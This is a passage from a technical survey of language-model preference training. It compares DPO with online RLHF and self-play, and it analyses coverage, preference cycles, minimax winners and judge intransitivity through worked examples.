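All these theorems measure the amount of data by the number of demonstrations, which is closer to label efficiency than to rollout efficiency. They also assume that the data come from the policy to be copied. This assumption fits supervised fine-tuning better than DPO, because the preferred response in a DPO pair only has to be better than the other response.

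### An offline loss that cannot separate two policies

Swamy and colleagues (2024) extend the concern to preferences with a small example. A policy fills the two blanks in "The ___ orbits around the ___" with "Earth", "Sun" or "Moon". In the only preference pair, "The Moon orbits around the Earth" is preferred to "The Moon orbits around the Sun". Because of a small flaw left by training, the policy puts "Earth" in the first blank with probability $\varepsilon$ and "Moon" otherwise. There are two candidate policies for the second blank.

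| First word | Probability | Policy 1 | Policy 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moon | $1-\varepsilon$ | Earth | Earth |
| Earth | $\varepsilon$ | Earth | Sun |

Both policies write the preferred sentence with probability $1-\varepsilon$ and never write the rejected one. Any loss that depends only on the probabilities of these two sentences, as DPO's does, is therefore equal for both. But when the first word is "Earth", Policy 1 writes that the Earth orbits the Earth, while Policy 2 writes a true sentence. A competent judge comparing samples from the two policies would therefore prefer Policy 2.

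Swamy and colleagues say that this is a problem for every offline method and that it gets worse with length, since longer responses give a policy more chances to go outside the data. The example proves the first claim but not that the problem grows with length. It has only two steps, and the mistake in the first blank doesn't make another mistake more likely. The data just don't show what to do after "Earth". A pretrained language model would probably still get the second blank right from what it learned before preference training. The SPO experiments don't include DPO, so they don't test how often this kind of failure happens.

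### Can a language model recover from its mistakes?

The usual argument for interactive training is that a policy is trained on its own mistakes and can learn to recover from them. Swamy and colleagues (2025) doubt that this applies to language models, because each step adds a token to the text and the model can't remove it without some way to backtrack.

A policy can recover from a mistake by what it writes next, so the objection holds only if recovery means deleting the mistake. In the orbit example, the policy can still finish the sentence correctly after an unwanted "Earth" in the first blank. A model can also correct itself later in an answer. How much this helps depends on how the answer is judged. A person reading an essay may forgive a clumsy phrase, so the penalty $\mu$ for one bad token is small. A program that requires a strict format may reject the whole answer because of one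 misplaced bracket, in which case the policy has to avoid the mistake in the first place.

Text also has an advantage over robotics because the effect of each action is known exactly. Rajaraman and colleagues' lower bound depends on the learner not knowing where actions lead. When the learner does know and the expert is deterministic, their algorithm's loss is at most of order $|\mathcal S|T^{3/2}/N$. This bound is not directly useful for language models, because every partial text is a separate state, and with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens there are about $10^{470}$ texts of 100 tokens. Still, a language model's developer knows what text each token will produce, but not how raters would judge text unlike any they have compared.

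*SequenceMatch* (2023) lets a model backtrack by adding a backspace action that deletes the last token, and trains the model to generate sequences that resemble the data. This worked better than ordinary next-token training in text generation and arithmetic. The improvement may not come from the backspace, because the new objective also gives the model guidance on sequences outside the data.

Others have applied inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from demonstrations and trains the policy to do well by it. The policy then learns to choose each token partly for its effect on the rest of the text. Wulfmeier, Bloesch and colleagues (2024), in *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that one such method amounts to next-token training with an extra term:

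$$\mathbb E_{(s,a,s')\sim\text{demonstrations}}\Big[-\log\pi(a\mid s)+\lambda\big(v(s)+\log\pi(a\mid s)-\gamma v(s')\big)^2\Big]$$

Here $s$ is the text so far, $a$ is the next token and $s'$ is the text after adding it. The function $v$ estimates how promising a partial text is, and $\gamma$ discounts later values. With $\lambda=0$, this is ordinary next-token training. A positive $\lambda$ ties each token's probability to the change in value it causes.

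Wulfmeier and colleagues fine-tuned T5 language models on school maths problems and news summaries. Inverse reinforcement learning gave small gains in quality over next-token training, most clearly in maths, and more varied answers. The method in the formula needs no samples from the policy, and the researchers conclude that this offline version can deliver the main improvements. Taking later text into account therefore seems to help a little, even without online training. These experiments used demonstrations, so they don't show whether the same is true for preference pairs.

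One result from Swamy and colleagues' summarisation experiments does fit compounding error. Online DPO helped much less with two-word summaries, which leave almost no room for mistakes to build up, than with full-length ones. The researchers instead attribute this to a smaller difference in difficulty between writing and judging when summaries are that short. Separating the two explanations would require a task where longer answers are no harder to write, relative to judging them.

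### How a preferred response can lose probability

DPO can also fail on a single-token response, where errors cannot compound. Its loss depends on how much the preferred response has gained in probability relative to the rejected one, so both can become less likely as long as the rejected one falls faster. The lost probability has to go to responses outside the pair.

Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, and the dataset compares only two of them. With $\beta=0.1$, two very different policies have the same DPO loss.

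| | Winner | Loser | Unlisted response | DPO loss | KL from reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.693 | 0 |
| Policy A | 0.54 | 0.06 | 0.40 | 0.589 | 0.22 |
| Policy B | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.90 | 0.589 | 0.59 |

Both policies make the winner nine times as likely as the loser. Policy A does this by moving probability from the loser to the winner, while Policy B takes probability from both and gives it to a response that no rater has compared with another response.

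Training can produce something like Policy B because all responses share the same weights. Suppose the loser has 100 words, the winner 200 and the unlisted response 500, and training can change only how strongly the policy favours length. Training then makes the winner more likely than the loser by favouring longer answers, which helps the longest response most. If each extra 100 words multiplies a response's relative probability by $e\approx2.72$, the winner falls from 30% to 3.6% and the unlisted response rises from 40% to 95%. The DPO loss still improves, from 0.693 to 0.644. A real network can change much more than length, and other pairs in the dataset may penalise long answers, but the same thing can happen with any feature that the data don't constrain.

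A fall in the winner's probability can be harmless. The winner was preferred to only one other response, and may still be worse than most of what the policy could write. In the three-response example used earlier to derive DPO, the response with a reward of 1 beats the one with a reward of 0, yet its probability falls from 0.30 to 0.29 under the optimal policy because a better response gains probability. Whether a fall is harmful depends on what the policy writes instead.

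### How much the dataset has to cover

*The Importance of Online Data* (Song et al., 2024) proves that offline methods need better coverage than online RLHF. Online RLHF needs less because of its KL penalty, as the closed-form solution shows. If the learned rewards for a prompt span a range of $B$ points, the optimal policy can make no response more than $e^{B/\beta}$ times as likely as it was under the reference policy. With $B=1$ and $\beta=0.1$, this factor is about 22,000, so a response that started with a probability of one in a billion stays below about one in 45,000, even if the reward model wrongly gives it the highest score. DPO's loss sets no such limit on responses outside the dataset. Its data must therefore cover anything that training might promote, while for online RLHF it can be enough to cover what policies fairly close to the reference would write.

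A developer can add the missing constraint to DPO by sampling from the policy and penalising its KL divergence from the reference. This requires no reward model or new labels. In the example above, the penalty at $\beta=0.1$ would be 0.022 for Policy A and 0.059 for Policy B, which breaks the tie in favour of A.

This closes only part of the gap between offline and online methods. Swamy and colleagues (2025) report that online methods also outperform offline ones on some fine-tuning problems where staying close to the reference policy isn't particularly useful.

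### A test with audio settings

An experiment on loudspeaker settings shows how DPO can affect responses outside its data, though the results can be interpreted in more than one way. In *Direct Preference Density Alignment for Conversational Audio Equalization*, Stylianou, Martinez Nuevo and colleagues (2026) trained small Qwen2.5 language models to turn requests such as "make it warmer" into a pair of numbers that adjust the sound. The models had to write each pair in a strict format, such as [1.5, -3.2].

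The researchers had about 90,000 records of whether listeners accepted a setting. For each request, they divided the density of accepted settings by the density of all settings offered, which gave a map of how likely listeners were to accept each setting. They used this map as the reward, so neither method needed a learned reward network.

The online method was group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a reinforcement-learning algorithm that generates several answers to each prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. Badly formatted answers received the lowest score, −1. DPO learned offline from pairs of answers ranked with the same map. The table shows the share of correctly formatted answers to requests about vocal clarity, a topic excluded from training.

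| KL penalty $\beta$ | GRPO, 0.5 billion parameters | GRPO, 1.5 billion | DPO, 0.5 billion | DPO, 1.5 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.1 | 100% | 100% | 47% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 100% | 100% | 81% | 69% |
| 1.0 | 94% | 100% | 98% | 10% |

Stylianou and colleagues attribute DPO's results to the mechanism described above. DPO widens the probability gap between the two answers in each pair, while the probabilities of all other answers, including malformed ones, change without supervision. They think the preferred answers themselves probably became less likely, especially when the penalty was weak. GRPO avoids this because it penalises any malformed answer as soon as it generates one.

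The row for $\beta=0$ doesn't support this explanation. With $\beta=0$, the DPO loss as the researchers write it is the same for every policy, so its gradient is zero and training should leave the model unchanged. Unless their code departed from the formula, the 0% is the untrained models' score with the short prompt used for trained models. (The untrained models reached 54% and 100% with a much more detailed prompt.) At some other settings, DPO may therefore have failed because it never taught the models the format, rather than because it made them lose it.

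Drift also doesn't easily explain the larger model's drop from 69% to 10%, since a stronger penalty should keep the policy closer to its starting point. The researchers suggest that a large $\beta$ can constrain the model so much that it can't follow the format. That would make sense if the starting model followed the format poorly.

They also ran DPO starting from the GRPO policy, using pairs built largely from its own answers. At $\beta=1.0$, the larger model then kept a format rate of 100% in four of five runs, compared with 10% for DPO alone. This fits the coverage argument, because the pairs now resembled what the policy wrote, but the policy had also already learned the format. Quality was less reliable. On a scale where 1 is the best setting for a request, scores ranged from 0.27 to 0.60, compared with 0.50 to 0.52 for GRPO alone.

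### What fresh samples fix and what a judge fixes

GRPO had two advantages over DPO in this experiment. It trained on its own answers, and a program could score every one of them correctly. Each advantage can be useful without the other, and they fix different problems.

Fresh samples show what the policy now writes, but on their own they can't show whether it is good. In the three-response example, they would show that 90% of Policy B's answers were the unlisted response. A KL penalty can use these samples to pull the policy back towards the reference, but it doesn't distinguish good new answers from bad ones.

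A reward model can distinguish the two policies if it generalises correctly. Suppose the winner is worth 1 point, the loser 0 and the unlisted response −1. Policy A then averages 0.14 points and Policy B −0.81, so reinforcement learning with an accurate reward model strongly favours A. If the reward model mistakenly gives the unlisted response 2 points, A's average becomes 1.34 and B's 1.89, and the difference of 0.037 in their KL penalties is far too small to offset B's lead. Fresh samples are harmful here because they let the policy find and exploit the reward model's mistake, which is how over-optimisation starts.

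When a reward model is used only on stored pairs, its soft labels can correct a misleading comparison between the two responses in a pair, as in Zhang and colleagues' method, but they don't constrain the probability of any other response.

Correcting the error in the orbit example takes both fresh samples and an accurate way to score them. Sampling would produce "The Earth orbits around the Earth", but a reward model fitted only to the pair about the Moon has no direct evidence that this is wrong. It would have to rely on knowledge from pretraining, just as the policy would. New human labels on the policy's own sentences would supply that evidence, and Swamy and colleagues (2024) accept that DPO would probably avoid the problem if it received such labels in frequent batches. Their simulator experiments also show that the reward model needs updating as the policy changes. When they froze it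 partway through training, performance consistently got worse, even though the policy was still learning online.

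## What happens when no single reward explains the preferences?

Reward models and DPO assume that a single reward explains what raters prefer, so neither can represent majority preferences that form a cycle. The minimax winner can handle cycles but lacks some useful properties of a reward. Model judges often produce cycles, but there is little evidence on how often human raters do so when comparing language-model answers.

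### How consistent people produce a cycle

Suppose three equal groups of raters compare the responses $a$, $c$ and $d$ to the same prompt.

| Group | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $a$ | $c$ | $d$ |
| 2 | $c$ | $d$ | $a$ |
| 3 | $d$ | $a$ | $c$ |

Each rater has a consistent ranking. But groups 1 and 3 prefer $a$ to $c$, groups 1 and 2 prefer $c$ to $d$, and groups 2 and 3 prefer $d$ to $a$, so every comparison has a two-thirds majority and the majorities form a cycle. According to *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026), Ramon Llull noticed this problem in thirteenth-century church elections. It is now named after Condorcet, who formalised it later.

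No reward can agree with all three majorities, because it would need $r(a)>r(c)>r(d)>r(a)$. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, also prove the converse, that some reward puts every pair in the majority's order if there is no cycle.

The Bradley-Terry model can fail even when preferences contain no cycle, because it constrains the probabilities as well as the order. If 73% of raters prefer A to B and 73% prefer B to C, each reward gap is one point, and the model predicts that 88% prefer A to C. If the true share is 60%, the ranking is still right but the predicted probability is wrong. Such preferences also violate strong stochastic transitivity, which requires the majority for A over C to be at least as large as each of the other two. Many studies test this condition, and a violation doesn't necessarily mean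 there is a cycle.

A single judge can also produce a cycle by judging different comparisons on different qualities. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) builds artificial cycles this way from chatbot answers with separate ratings for qualities such as helpfulness and honesty. In each cycle, the first answer beats the second on one quality, the second beats the third on another, and the third beats the first on yet another.

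### What a reward model and DPO do with a cycle

A reward model trained on a cycle settles on a compromise. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, explain that with unlimited comparisons and a fully expressive network, Bradley-Terry training ranks responses by their Borda score. This is the average share of raters who prefer a response to an alternative $z$ drawn at random from the comparison pool. At the minimum of the loss, every response $y$ satisfies

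$$\mathbb{E}_z\big[\sigma(r(y)-r(z))\big]=\mathbb{E}_z\big[P(y\succ z)\big]$$

The right-hand side is the Borda score, and the left-hand side rises with $r(y)$, so the two rankings agree.

In the example with equal groups, all three responses have the same Borda score, so they get the same reward and the policy stays at the reference policy. If the groups instead make up 40%, 35% and 25% of raters, the cycle remains but the scores differ. The last column assumes that the reference policy chooses each response a third of the time and that $\beta=0.05$.

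| Response | Majority win | Borda score | Fitted reward | Policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a$ | 65% prefer it to $c$ | 52.5% | 0.07 | 21% |
| $c$ | 75% prefer it to $d$ | 55.0% | 0.13 | 79% |
| $d$ | 60% prefer it to $a$ | 42.5% | −0.20 | 0.1% |

The policy mostly answers $c$, even though 65% of raters prefer $a$ to $c$. A policy that always answered $a$ would beat it about 62% of the time.

DPO has the same problem, because a fully expressive policy trained on the same pairs reaches the same probabilities. Swamy and colleagues prove in the SPO paper that, if the KL penalty is negligible, neither two-stage RLHF nor DPO finds the minimax winner for some preferences. They add that either method might approach the minimax winner on average if it often received fresh comparisons of the policy's own samples.

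The Borda score depends on which alternatives are in the pool. Halpern and colleagues consider this weakness especially relevant to language models, which produce many paraphrases of the same answer. Adding a near-copy of $c$ to the example gives $a$ another opponent that it beats. The Borda score of $a$ rises to 56.7% and that of $c$ falls to 53.3%, so the reward model now ranks $a$ above $c$, even though nobody's opinion has changed.

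### An evenly split population

A reward model can also turn a tiny error into a lopsided policy when the preferences contain no cycle. Suppose half of all raters prefer $a$ and half prefer $b$, which equal rewards describe perfectly. A developer who asks 400 raters might find that 210 choose $a$, which gives a reward gap of $\log(210/190)\approx0.1$. An error of this size is typical because the standard error of the gap is $2/\sqrt{400}=0.1$.

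If the reference policy is 50–50 and $\beta=0.05$, the odds of answering $a$ become

$$e^{0.1/0.05}=e^2\approx7.4\ \text{to}\ 1$$

The policy answers $a$ about 88% of the time and $b$ about 12%. With $\beta=0.5$, the same error would produce only a 55–45 split. To keep the split within 55–45 at $\beta=0.05$, the error would have to be at most 0.01, which takes about 40,000 labels on this one pair. DPO trained on the same 210 votes would produce the same 88–12 policy.

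The minimax winner doesn't solve the problem of an evenly split population either, though Swamy and colleagues use that problem as an argument against reward models. With 210 of 400 votes for $a$, the minimax winner of the measured preferences is to answer $a$ every time. Even if the developer measured a perfect tie, every policy would be a minimax winner, including one that ignored half the population. More labels or a stronger KL penalty would reduce this kind of sensitivity, but neither would remove a true cycle.

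### Copeland and minimax winners

Swamy and colleagues illustrate the choice between responses with a four-option example. Let $\mathcal P(x,y)=2P(x\succ y)-1$, which is 1 if all raters prefer $x$, −1 if all prefer $y$, and 0 if they split evenly. Each row in the table gives one option's results against the others. The entry $t$ is 1 if $b$ beats $c$ and 0 if they tie, and the winners are the same either way.

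| | against $a$ | against $b$ | against $c$ | against $d$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a$ | 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| $b$ | −1 | 0 | $t$ | −1 | $t-2$ |
| $c$ | −1 | $-t$ | 0 | 1 | $-t$ |
| $d$ | 1 | 1 | −1 | 0 | 1 |

A Copeland winner is an option that beats the largest number of others. Here $a$ and $d$ tie with two wins each, but neither is a safe choice because $d$ beats $a$ and $c$ beats $d$.

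The minimax winner is the distribution $p$ over options that does best against its toughest opponent:

$$p^*=\arg\max_p\,\min_q\;\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p,\;y\sim q}\big[\mathcal P(x,y)\big]$$

In this example it chooses $a$, $c$ and $d$ a third of the time each. Against $a$, this mixture ties, loses and wins equally often, so its average score is $(0-1+1)/3=0$. Its averages against $c$ and $d$ are also 0, and its average against $b$ is positive, at $(2-t)/3$. No option or mixture of options can beat it more than half the time.

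An entry of 1 means that raters are unanimous, and raters with consistent preferences can't be unanimous on every comparison in a cycle. But majority votes can produce the same wins and losses. Three equal groups with the rankings $abcd$, $cdab$ and $dabc$ produce the table with $t=1$, and their minimax winner is again an equal mixture of $a$, $c$ and $d$.

In the earlier example with unequal groups of 40%, 35% and 25%, the mixture is 50% $a$, 20% $c$ and 30% $d$. The smallest share goes to $c$, the response that the reward model scored highest. No value of $\beta$ would make the reward-based policy match this mixture, because from a uniform reference policy it always makes $c$ the most likely response.

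Swamy and colleagues say that training a reward model is like finding a Copeland winner. According to Halpern and colleagues, this is true only if the developer first replaces the labels for each pair with the majority label, as many do. Otherwise the reward follows the Borda score, which counts the size of each win. The Copeland and Borda rules agree in the four-option table because all its entries are −1, 0 or 1.

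A minimax winner always exists, by the minimax theorem. If a reward explains the preferences, the response with the highest reward beats all others, so the minimax winner is the policy that maximises reward without a KL penalty. That policy gives all its probability to the highest-reward response, even if it beats the next-best response only 51% of the time.

If $p$ is a minimax winner for each of two populations, it is also a minimax winner for the two combined. The combined margins are a weighted average of the separate ones, so if $p$'s average margin is never negative in either population, it can't be negative in the merged one. Swamy and colleagues consider this important for reusing preference datasets. Adding near-copies of a response doesn't distort the result. In the example with unequal groups, a paraphrase of $c$ shares $c$'s 20%.

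The drawback of majority margins is that they ignore how strongly people object. Suppose 51% of raters rank three responses $a$, $c$, $b$ and the other 49% rank them $c$, $b$, $a$. There is no cycle, and a majority prefers $a$ to each alternative, so the minimax winner always gives $a$, the last choice of nearly half the population. The Borda score favours $c$, which is everyone's first or second choice. Halpern and colleagues describe this as a preference for broad acceptability, which critics of the Borda rule say can favour bland answers. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) argues that an aligned model should return the response that beats every other, whenever there is one. Which rule is better depends on what a developer owes to a large minority, which preference data cannot determine.

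### How often human raters form cycles

In *TASTE* (Zhu, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026), two panels of five professional designers ranked images from four generators on nine criteria. No individual designer's judgments contained a cycle, so any cycle in a panel's majority votes must come from combining different designers' judgments. If designers ranked the images at random, a panel of five would form a cycle on about 21% of prompts, and the actual rate was at or below this for every criterion. These results don't reveal much about designers in general, because a 3–2 majority can easily arise by chance, and a few such majorities can form a cycle that a larger panel wouldn't show.

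Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two chatbots, collects votes on text, but its data combines many different prompts. *Cost-Aware Best-LLM Identification using Dueling Feedback* (2026) reports that GPT-4 beat every other model in a selection from this data. Strong stochastic transitivity failed for some weaker models, such as RWKV-4-Raven-14B, alpaca-13b and dolly-v2-12b. A Bradley-Terry model would therefore get some win rates wrong but could still identify the best model.

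People disagree more systematically about moral questions. Chawla and colleagues analysed human choices from the Moral Machine, an online experiment about whom a runaway car should hit. They fitted a mixture of Bradley-Terry rankings to the choices and estimated that the best fit was equivalent to about 2.6 equally common rankings. Several rankings can coexist without forming a cycle, so this is evidence of disagreement rather than intransitivity.

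None of these studies measures how often human majorities form cycles over several answers to the same prompt.

### Cycles in model judges

Language models used as judges have received much more attention. In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) asked two OpenAI models to compare answers from sets of three chatbots, showing each pair in both orders. In *LFQA-HP-1M*, Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury (2026) tested three newer judges on long answers to questions.

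| Study | Judge | Share of cases that violate transitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo | 4.0–8.5% |
| Xu and colleagues | GPT-3.5-Turbo | 20.9–22.9% |
| Jahan and colleagues | GPT-4o | 4.7% |
| Jahan and colleagues | Llama-4-Scout | 12.2% |
| Jahan and colleagues | Gemini-2.5-flash | 15.3% |

A judge that flipped a coin for each of three pairs would produce a cycle 25% of the time, so GPT-3.5-Turbo was barely more consistent than chance. (Jahan and colleagues leave out sets where two verdicts already settle the matter, so their rates aren't directly comparable with those of Xu and colleagues.)

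Much of the inconsistency comes from position bias, a tendency to favour an answer because of where it appears in the prompt. This bias affected more than 96% of GPT-3.5-Turbo's cases. But GPT-4-Turbo still produced some cycles when none of its three verdicts changed with the order of the answers, and it produced the most cycles when the chatbots were about equally good. This matters for methods such as SPO, which compare samples from the same policy and so constantly require the judge to choose between answers of similar quality.

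Stronger models seem to be more consistent. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) tested 20 models' own preferences between Quora questions and found a correlation of −0.67 between capability and the chance of a cycle. Leaving out models with strong position bias weakened the correlation to −0.60, and the corresponding rank correlation was no longer statistically significant.

### Are the cycles just noise?

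Even if every rater shared one ranking, random errors could produce an apparent cycle in a small sample. Chawla and colleagues tested whether such noise explains inconsistent choices in seven open-weight models. They had each model compare every pair many times, varying the order and wording, and compared the violations of strong stochastic transitivity with those expected from a single noisy ranking. In nearly all cases, the violations were too large for such a ranking to explain, and controlling for order and wording didn't remove them.

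In one Moral Machine example, gpt-oss-20b chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly preferred sacrificing the old woman to sacrificing the athlete. Chawla and colleagues suggest that language models learn several coherent sets of values from many authors and annotators, and that each answer draws on one of these sets. A mixture of rankings often predicted the models' choices better than a single ranking did.

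The results on factual questions cast doubt on this interpretation. It took the equivalent of almost five rankings to describe OLMo 3 7B's answers about which of two US cities had more people. There is only one correct ranking of cities by population, so the different rankings can't reflect different values. They might reflect different rough ways of guessing, such as judging a city by its fame. For several other models, the fit found a single ranking even though the choices violated transitivity, so something other than multiple rankings must have caused those violations. The noise objection is therefore weak for model judges, but there is too little evidence to settle it for human raters.

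Even if cycles exist, they may not matter. A cycle among three poor answers is harmless if a fourth answer beats them all. With three responses, only one in sixteen of the possible ways to divide a large population among the six rankings produces a cycle, but cycles become much more likely with more responses. Liu and colleagues prove that with three or more raters, the chance of at least one cycle approaches certainty as the number of responses grows, assuming each rater's ranking is a random draw from a certain family of distributions.

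In Liu and colleagues' model, the chance that any response beats all the others also shrinks towards zero as the pool of responses grows. With three raters, it falls by roughly a factor of ten when there are a hundred times as many responses. The result requires that no ranking or response be overwhelmingly favoured as the pool grows, which seems unrealistic for many prompts. Raters who ask for the capital of France will nearly all prefer a correct answer to a wrong one, and the remaining cycles would be among correct answers with slightly different wording. The result is more plausible for requests such as a poem or an opinion, where many answers are about equally good.

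### Would users want a random answer?

A minimax winner may give different answers to the same question, which could be unwelcome in medical or legal advice. Liu and colleagues prove that, apart from ties, it gives a single answer whenever a majority prefers one response over each of the others. Some variation is also normal for language models, since they already sample their answers.

Randomising doesn't make people happier on average in the example with three equal groups. Always answering $a$ gives one group its first choice, one its second and one its third, while the equal mixture gives everyone a one-in-three chance of each. The mixture is fairer over many requests, but a person who asks only once may get their last choice. For decisions that affect everybody at once, such as which requests an assistant should refuse, a developer may prefer a fixed rule to one that changes at random,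 even though some majority would vote against the fixed rule.

### Giving different people different rewards

The cycle in the first example disappears if the reward depends on who is asking. Each group has a consistent ranking, so a reward $r(x,y,u)$, where $u$ is the user, can represent all the preferences exactly. The policy can then give everyone their first choice, which is $a$ for group 1, $c$ for group 2 and $d$ for group 3. The minimax winner gives users their first choice only a third of the time.

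Chawla and colleagues cite several ways to account for differences between raters. A reward model can predict a distribution of scores instead of one number, infer which type of rater produced a label, take information about the user as an input, or combine several rewards in a mixture. Direct methods can use the same information. DPO, for example, could train a policy that receives a description of the user along with the prompt. Personalisation therefore avoids the assumption that everybody shares one reward, but it doesn't favour methods with or without a separate reward model.

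To personalise a reward model, a developer has to know which rater gave each label and collect enough labels from each person to learn how their preferences differ from other people's. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) introduces a dataset designed partly for this purpose, in which at least ten people annotated each of 2,582 prompts. The median annotator completed 26 conversations, compared with six in PRISM, an earlier dataset. Even 26 conversations are far too few to train a reward model from scratch, so a personalised model would have to learn most of its reward from other people's labels.

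A personalised reward also requires information about the user. If a new user reveals nothing about their tastes, or if one answer has to serve everyone, the developer still has to combine the groups' preferences, by Borda score, minimax winner or some other rule. And if a single person's preferences form a cycle, knowing who they are doesn't help unless the model can also infer which quality they care about in each comparison.

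## Why is training two policies against each other unstable, and does self-play avoid it?

Two policies trained against each other can cycle instead of converging, because each adapts to an opponent that is also changing. Self-play needs only one policy, but it has the same problem when preferences form a cycle. SPO's theorem covers the average of all the policies in a run, while developers normally deploy only one. Later methods make the final policy converge, though there is little evidence on how much this matters for language models.

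### Rock-paper-scissors with two learners

In the older approach, called dueling, two policies answer the same prompt and a judge picks the better answer. Each policy is trained to beat the other. The goal is a Nash equilibrium, a pair of policies where neither can gain by changing alone. In this game, each equilibrium policy is a minimax winner.

Rock-paper-scissors is a small example of cyclic preferences, and its only equilibrium is to play each option a third of the time. A standard learning rule, known as Hedge or multiplicative weights, makes each option more likely according to how well it does against the opponent:

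$$p_{t+1}(i)\;\propto\;p_t(i)\,e^{\eta\, r_t(i)}$$

Here $r_t(i)$ is the average score of option $i$ against the opponent's current policy, with 1 for a win, 0 for a tie and −1 for a loss, and $\eta$ is the step size.

Suppose both players start with 50% rock, 25% paper and 25% scissors, and $\eta=1$. Rock wins and loses equally often, so it scores 0. Paper scores $0.5-0.25=0.25$, and scissors scores −0.25. The rule multiplies the three probabilities by 1, 1.28 and 0.78 and rescales them, which gives 49%, 32% and 19%. The players make the same updates, so each row below describes both. The last column is the KL divergence from the equilibrium to the policy.

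| Step | Rock | Paper | Scissors | Distance from equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 25% | 25% | 0.06 |
| 2 | 49% | 32% | 19% | 0.07 |
| 4 | 32% | 53% | 15% | 0.12 |
| 6 | 13% | 61% | 26% | 0.19 |
| 8 | 8% | 35% | 57% | 0.29 |
| 10 | 14% | 10% | 76% | 0.40 |
| 12 | 45% | 3% | 52% | 0.54 |
| 14 | 81% | 4% | 15% | 0.71 |

Too much rock favors paper, too much paper favors scissors, and too much scissors favors rock again. After 13 updates the players have completed a full cycle and are much further from equilibrium than when they started. An opponent who always played paper would beat the last policy 83% of the time, counting ties as half a win. The average of the 14 policies, which plays 33% rock, 29% paper and 38% scissors, is much better, because no opponent can beat it more than about 54.5% of the time.

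The drift outwards isn't an accident of these numbers. The three scores always add up to zero, so taking logarithms of the update rule and averaging over the options gives

$$\mathrm{KL}(u\,\|\,p_{t+1})-\mathrm{KL}(u\,\|\,p_t)=\log\sum_i p_t(i)\,e^{\eta\, r_t(i)}\;\ge\;0$$

where $u$ is the equilibrium. The right-hand side can't be negative, because a policy's average score against a copy of itself is zero and the exponential function curves upwards. If the players start from different policies, one of them can move closer to equilibrium for a while, but their total distance still never falls.

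Smaller steps slow the drift but don't reverse it. Halving $\eta$ cuts the drift per update to about a quarter and doubles the number of updates in a lap, so the players drift about half as far per lap. With infinitely small steps, they would circle forever at the same distance.

Real training also has to estimate the scores from samples. *Stochastic Multiplicative Weights Updates in Zero-Sum Games* (2021) proves that players who learn from sampled moves also end up near the boundary, where some option has almost no probability, even if the equilibrium uses every option. *Chaos, Extremism and Optimism* (2020) shows that players move away from equilibrium in almost all zero-sum games. The boundary is a particular problem for a policy that learns from its own samples, because it rarely samples some options there. In the last row of the table, paper is the best reply to the current policy, but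 four samples from that policy would contain no paper about 87% of the time.

### Adversarial training with neural networks

Neural networks add difficulties that this small game doesn't have. In a generative adversarial network, one network, the generator, produces images, and another, the discriminator, is trained to tell them from real photographs. If the discriminator becomes too accurate too soon, the generator gets little guidance on how to improve. The generator may also settle on a few kinds of image that fool the current discriminator, then switch to others once the discriminator learns to detect them. Similarly, in adversarial imitation learning, a discriminator is trained to tell the policy's behaviour from an expert's. Its output serves as the policy's reward, so the reward keeps changing as the discriminator trains.

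Swamy and colleagues suggest in the SPO paper that these instabilities explain why researchers have rarely used dueling outside bandit problems. They also point out that two large models may not fit in memory. A common training setup needs about 16 bytes per parameter, so a policy with 8 billion parameters needs roughly 128 GB, not counting memory for the text it processes, and training a second policy doubles that. These concerns are reasonable, but the paper's experiments don't include a duel between two policies, so they don't measure how much more stable self-play is.

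### How SPO trains one policy

For a language model, SPO repeats these steps:

1. Sample $k$ responses to a prompt from the current policy, where $k$ is at least 2.
2. Ask the judge to compare every pair.
3. Give each response its average result against the others as a reward.
4. Divide that reward equally among the response's tokens.
5. Update the policy with an ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm such as PPO, then take fresh samples.

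Suppose $k=4$ and the judge's six verdicts are that A beats B, B beats C, C beats A, and all three beat D.

| | against A | against B | against C | against D | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 1 | −1 | 1 | 0.33 |
| B | −1 | – | 1 | 1 | 0.33 |
| C | 1 | −1 | – | 1 | 0.33 |
| D | −1 | −1 | −1 | – | −1 |

The update makes D less likely and treats A, B and C equally, although they form a cycle. Expressed as win rates, the rewards are two thirds for each of those three and zero for D, which gives the same ranking.

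Suppose the next batch contains A twice, B once and C once. Each copy of A ties with the other, beats B and loses to C, so its reward is now 0. B gets −0.33 because it loses to both copies of A, and C gets 0.33 because it beats both. The reward for A has fallen even though neither the response nor the judge has changed. SPO's reward therefore depends on the current policy, which is also why the policy can circle, since the reward favours C once A becomes common.

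Dividing the reward among the steps of a trajectory doesn't change which policy is best, because the pieces still add up to the same total. Swamy and colleagues found that dividing it this way made learning in simulators much faster.

### Why one policy is enough

The proof uses the symmetry of comparisons. Let $\mathcal P(p,q)$ be the average score of policy $p$ against policy $q$, which ranges from −1 to 1. One player's gain is the other's loss, so $\mathcal P(p,q)=-\mathcal P(q,p)$, and a policy scores 0 against itself.

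Suppose two players start from the same policy and use the same learning algorithm, sharing any random choices it makes. Each option then scores equally well for either player, so both make the same update in every round and their policies stay identical. Training a single policy by comparing it with itself therefore produces the same sequence of policies.

The quality of the result depends on the algorithm's regret, $\mathrm{Reg}(T)$. This is how much more the best fixed policy would have scored over $T$ rounds than the policies that the algorithm chose. In self-play the learner's own total is always zero, so the regret is just the total score of the best fixed opponent. Dividing by $T$ gives that opponent's score against the average policy $\bar p$:

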